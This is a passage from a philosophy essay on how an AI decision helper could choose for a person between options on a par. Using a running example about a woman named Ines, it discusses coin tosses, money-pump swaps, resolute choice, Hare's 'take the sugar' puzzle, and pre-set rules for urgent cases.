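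Chang's and Wang's views differ when someone has little at stake and plenty of time. Suppose Ines spends an idle Sunday choosing between two holidays that are on a par. On Chang's view, she should commit to one or drift into it, but not toss a coin. Yet Chang considers drifting rational even when someone becomes a lawyer because it is the path of least resistance, and choosing a holiday by coin toss seems no worse. Chang could reply that a drifter still chooses the option herself, while someone who tosses a coin lets the toss settle the matter. But Ines also chooses to follow the coin, and she can ignore it. For small choices, Wang's view is easier to accept.

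Ines has sufficient reason to live either life, but tossing a coin still seems the wrong way to choose between them. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, explains what she would lose. He compares people making ordinary decisions to detectives looking for the best answer, and people making hard choices to authors. Someone choosing between music and accountancy is deciding whether to be a person who puts artistic pleasure before financial security. Kozlovski accepts that an algorithm could easily produce an answer, but thinks that people who took it would give up the power to shape who they are.

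He thinks delegation is wrong when the choice is hard, not when the stakes are high, since people already let machines trade stocks and drive cars. This goes too far, because it would count against letting a machine pick a toaster when that choice is hard. Ines can hand over hundreds of small hard choices and still decide what kind of person to be, including whether to be someone who doesn't fuss over such choices.

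Some people might be glad to have a big decision taken from them. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, which arise when a machine does something for which nobody can properly be held responsible. Most writers want to close these gaps. But if Ines is going to blame herself whichever life she picks, she might prefer not to be the one who picked. She couldn't take credit for the choice either, though, and being sent home by a coin toss wouldn't make her someone her father can count on, which is what she wants to be.

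Ines may still ask for a coin toss. Halevy and colleagues identify three reasons why people deliberately randomize: they are indifferent, they want to hedge, or they can't rank the options. So the helper shouldn't conclude from her request that she thinks the lives are equally good. Fairness doesn't require a coin toss here either. Yudkowsky suggests one when two people want different juices, you can carry only one kind, and there is none that both would like. Each of those people has a claim to a fair chance. Ines's ideals belong to one person, and neither ideal would itself suffer if it weren't chosen.

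### Swaps that leave her worse off

A helper that treats each choice between options on a par as free to go either way can leave a person worse off over a series of choices. In Broome's puzzle, Ines turned down a research post with a technician and later accepted the same post without one. Suppose instead that she already has the post with the technician, and the helper tosses a coin to decide whether to swap it for the family life. If it swaps, it tosses again to decide whether she should return to research without the technician. Each swap is between options on a par, but a quarter of the time Ines ends up with the worse post.

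More offers can make the loss bigger. Suppose the technician had raised the research life's discovery score from 8 to 8.5, and that each return to research lowers that score by another half point. A helper that accepts every permissible swap can take her from 8.5 to 8, then 7.5, 7 and 6.5. It would refuse a research life with a score of 6, because the family life is better than that one at every permissible weight. The losses therefore stop at 6.5, but she may already have given up two points of discovery without gaining anything in return.

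Chang proposed a rule in 2005 that blocks the first loss. Someone who chose the family life when she could have had the better post may not then choose the worse post over the family life. If nobody had ever offered her the better post, she would have been free to choose the worse one. So whether she may take the worse post depends on what she has already turned down as well as on how that post compares with the family life.

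On Chang's view, practical reason permits you to choose either of two options, on the condition that your other choices allow it, only when the options are on a par. She uses this conditional permission to distinguish parity from similar relations, and she thinks only a fourth relation, beyond better, worse and equal, can explain it.

The helper can follow the rule by keeping a record of the options it has given up for Ines. It should never accept an option worse than one of these unless something else relevant has changed. For example, if her father moved in with her sister across the country, the family life would be different and the helper would have to compare the options again.

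Decision theorists call this policy resolute choice, which means following a plan that takes account of what you did before and binds you later. *Hard Choices* distinguishes it from commitment, which needn't depend on the past and doesn't bind anyone in the future. So the helper can stick to a plan even though it can't commit on Ines's behalf.

The plan should bind only the helper. Chang later accepted that people can rationally change direction at a loss. If Ines commits to research after the technician has gone, the worse post may be the best remaining way to live by that commitment. A helper that obeyed the rule and refused the post would protect her from losing a technician, but it would also deny her the life she had chosen.

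### Sealed boxes and a little sugar

The philosopher Caspar Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considered people who have no preference between two things and still have none after a small improvement to either. This causes a different problem when they don't know which of the two they are choosing. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, explains Hare's puzzle with an example. You have no preference between a skiing trip and a beach trip, and an extra $20 wouldn't change that. Vouchers for the trips are in two closed boxes, one in each, and a fair coin determined which went where. Then someone adds $20 to the larger box.

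| | If the coin landed heads | If the coin landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing and $20 | Beach and $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

It seems obvious that you should take the larger box. Doody shows that the reasons for this conflict with another plausible principle:

1. Without the $20, each box offers an even chance of either trip, so you should be indifferent between them.
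2. With the $20, the larger box is better than it was before, however the coin landed, so you should prefer it to the same box without the money.
3. If you prefer one thing to a second and are indifferent between the second and a third, you should prefer the first to the third.
4. So you should prefer the larger box with the $20 to the regular box.
5. But however the coin landed, you don't prefer what is in the larger box to what is in the regular one. If an option can't turn out to be preferable, nothing requires you to prefer it.

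Lines 4 and 5 can't both be right. Doody reports that most philosophers give up either the principle behind line 1 or the one behind line 5, and that the best reason for keeping one is a reason to reject the other. People who accept line 1 think only the possible outcomes and their probabilities matter, while people who accept line 5 think it also matters which outcome of one box occurs with which outcome of the other, because that determines how the boxes actually compare. Hare favors taking the $20, because anything you can say for the regular box you can also say for the larger one, which has money in it as well.

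Suppose Ines is sent two sealed letters. One offers the research post and the other a job near her father, and a coin toss decided which is which. The first letter also comes with an assistant who would raise the discovery score of either life by half a point. The helper must accept one letter today without opening it. If closeness has a weight of 0.4, the first letter has an average score of 5.8 and the second 5.5. At a weight of 0.6, the averages are 5.7 and 5.5. The first letter has the higher average at every permissible weight, so the weights model gives the same answer as Hare.

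A helper that relies on extrapolation can go wrong in this puzzle. Fred's helper could ask what he would want if he knew what was in the boxes, and the answer was box B. If Ines knew what was in the letters, she would find the two lives on a par, with or without the assistant, and would have no settled preference, however the coin landed. A helper that acted only on her better-informed preferences would therefore see no reason to take the first letter, and might leave the assistant behind. What she would prefer if she knew more is a poor guide here because the helper has to choose before anyone knows more.

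Repetition makes the case for taking the sugar stronger. Suppose you face a hundred pairs of boxes like Hare's. Whether you always take the larger box or always the regular one, you will get about fifty trips of each kind. The two policies will typically differ by about eight skiing trips, but always taking the larger box will also bring you $2,000 more, or about $250 for each of those eight trips. An extra $20 couldn't settle your choice between skiing and the beach, but $250 might. This argument is strongest for small choices that come up often, whereas Ines will choose a life only once or twice.

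Hare's puzzle also qualifies Chang's remark that flipping a coin is fine for choosing between black boxes. A coin flip is fine if you know nothing that favors either box, but not if someone has put money in one of them. If the helper can open the letters, the puzzle no longer arises. The helper then faces an ordinary hard choice and should ask Ines.

### When there is no time to ask

Chang's design works best for decisions like hiring, where a committee has time to meet. Wang objects that people often build machines to avoid making the choices themselves. A self-driving car might meet many hard choices on one journey, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could cause a crash. Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading, healthcare and war, and suggests concentrating on agents that don't have to choose very often or very fast. He also notes that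 people have long relied on ordinary software that can't recognize hard choices, apparently without minding. AI agents make the problem more pressing because they are more general and people supervise them less closely.

Chang is involved in a second, early-stage project that will have to address this objection. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, it would give senior American and British commanders personalized algorithms that recognize hard choices in war games and in the field. Its leader is Bryce Goodman, who argued that hard choices limit what machines can decide. Commanders can stop to think about values during a war game but may not be able to under fire.

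People can avoid some of this by choosing a rule in advance. In Wang's example of liver transplants, one possible rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital. Officials can take months over the hard choice of how large the penalty should be, and the computer then applies the rule as soon as a liver arrives. Ines could do the same by telling the helper, on a quiet evening, to book her a seat if her father goes into hospital while she is on the ice and the last flight before a storm leaves within the hour. She could give this instruction for emergencies without committing to the family life.

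Sometimes no rule covers the case and the helper has to decide. If one option leaves both lives open to Ines, the helper should take it. If neither does, it can toss a coin or go by its forecast of what she would choose. Wang points out that randomizing is fast, takes few resources and is perhaps fairer, but makes it harder to hold an agent accountable for what it did. A forecast at least gives the helper a reason it can explain to her afterward. Either way, it should soon tell her what it did and what she can still undo, and it shouldn't treat the outcome as evidence of what she values.
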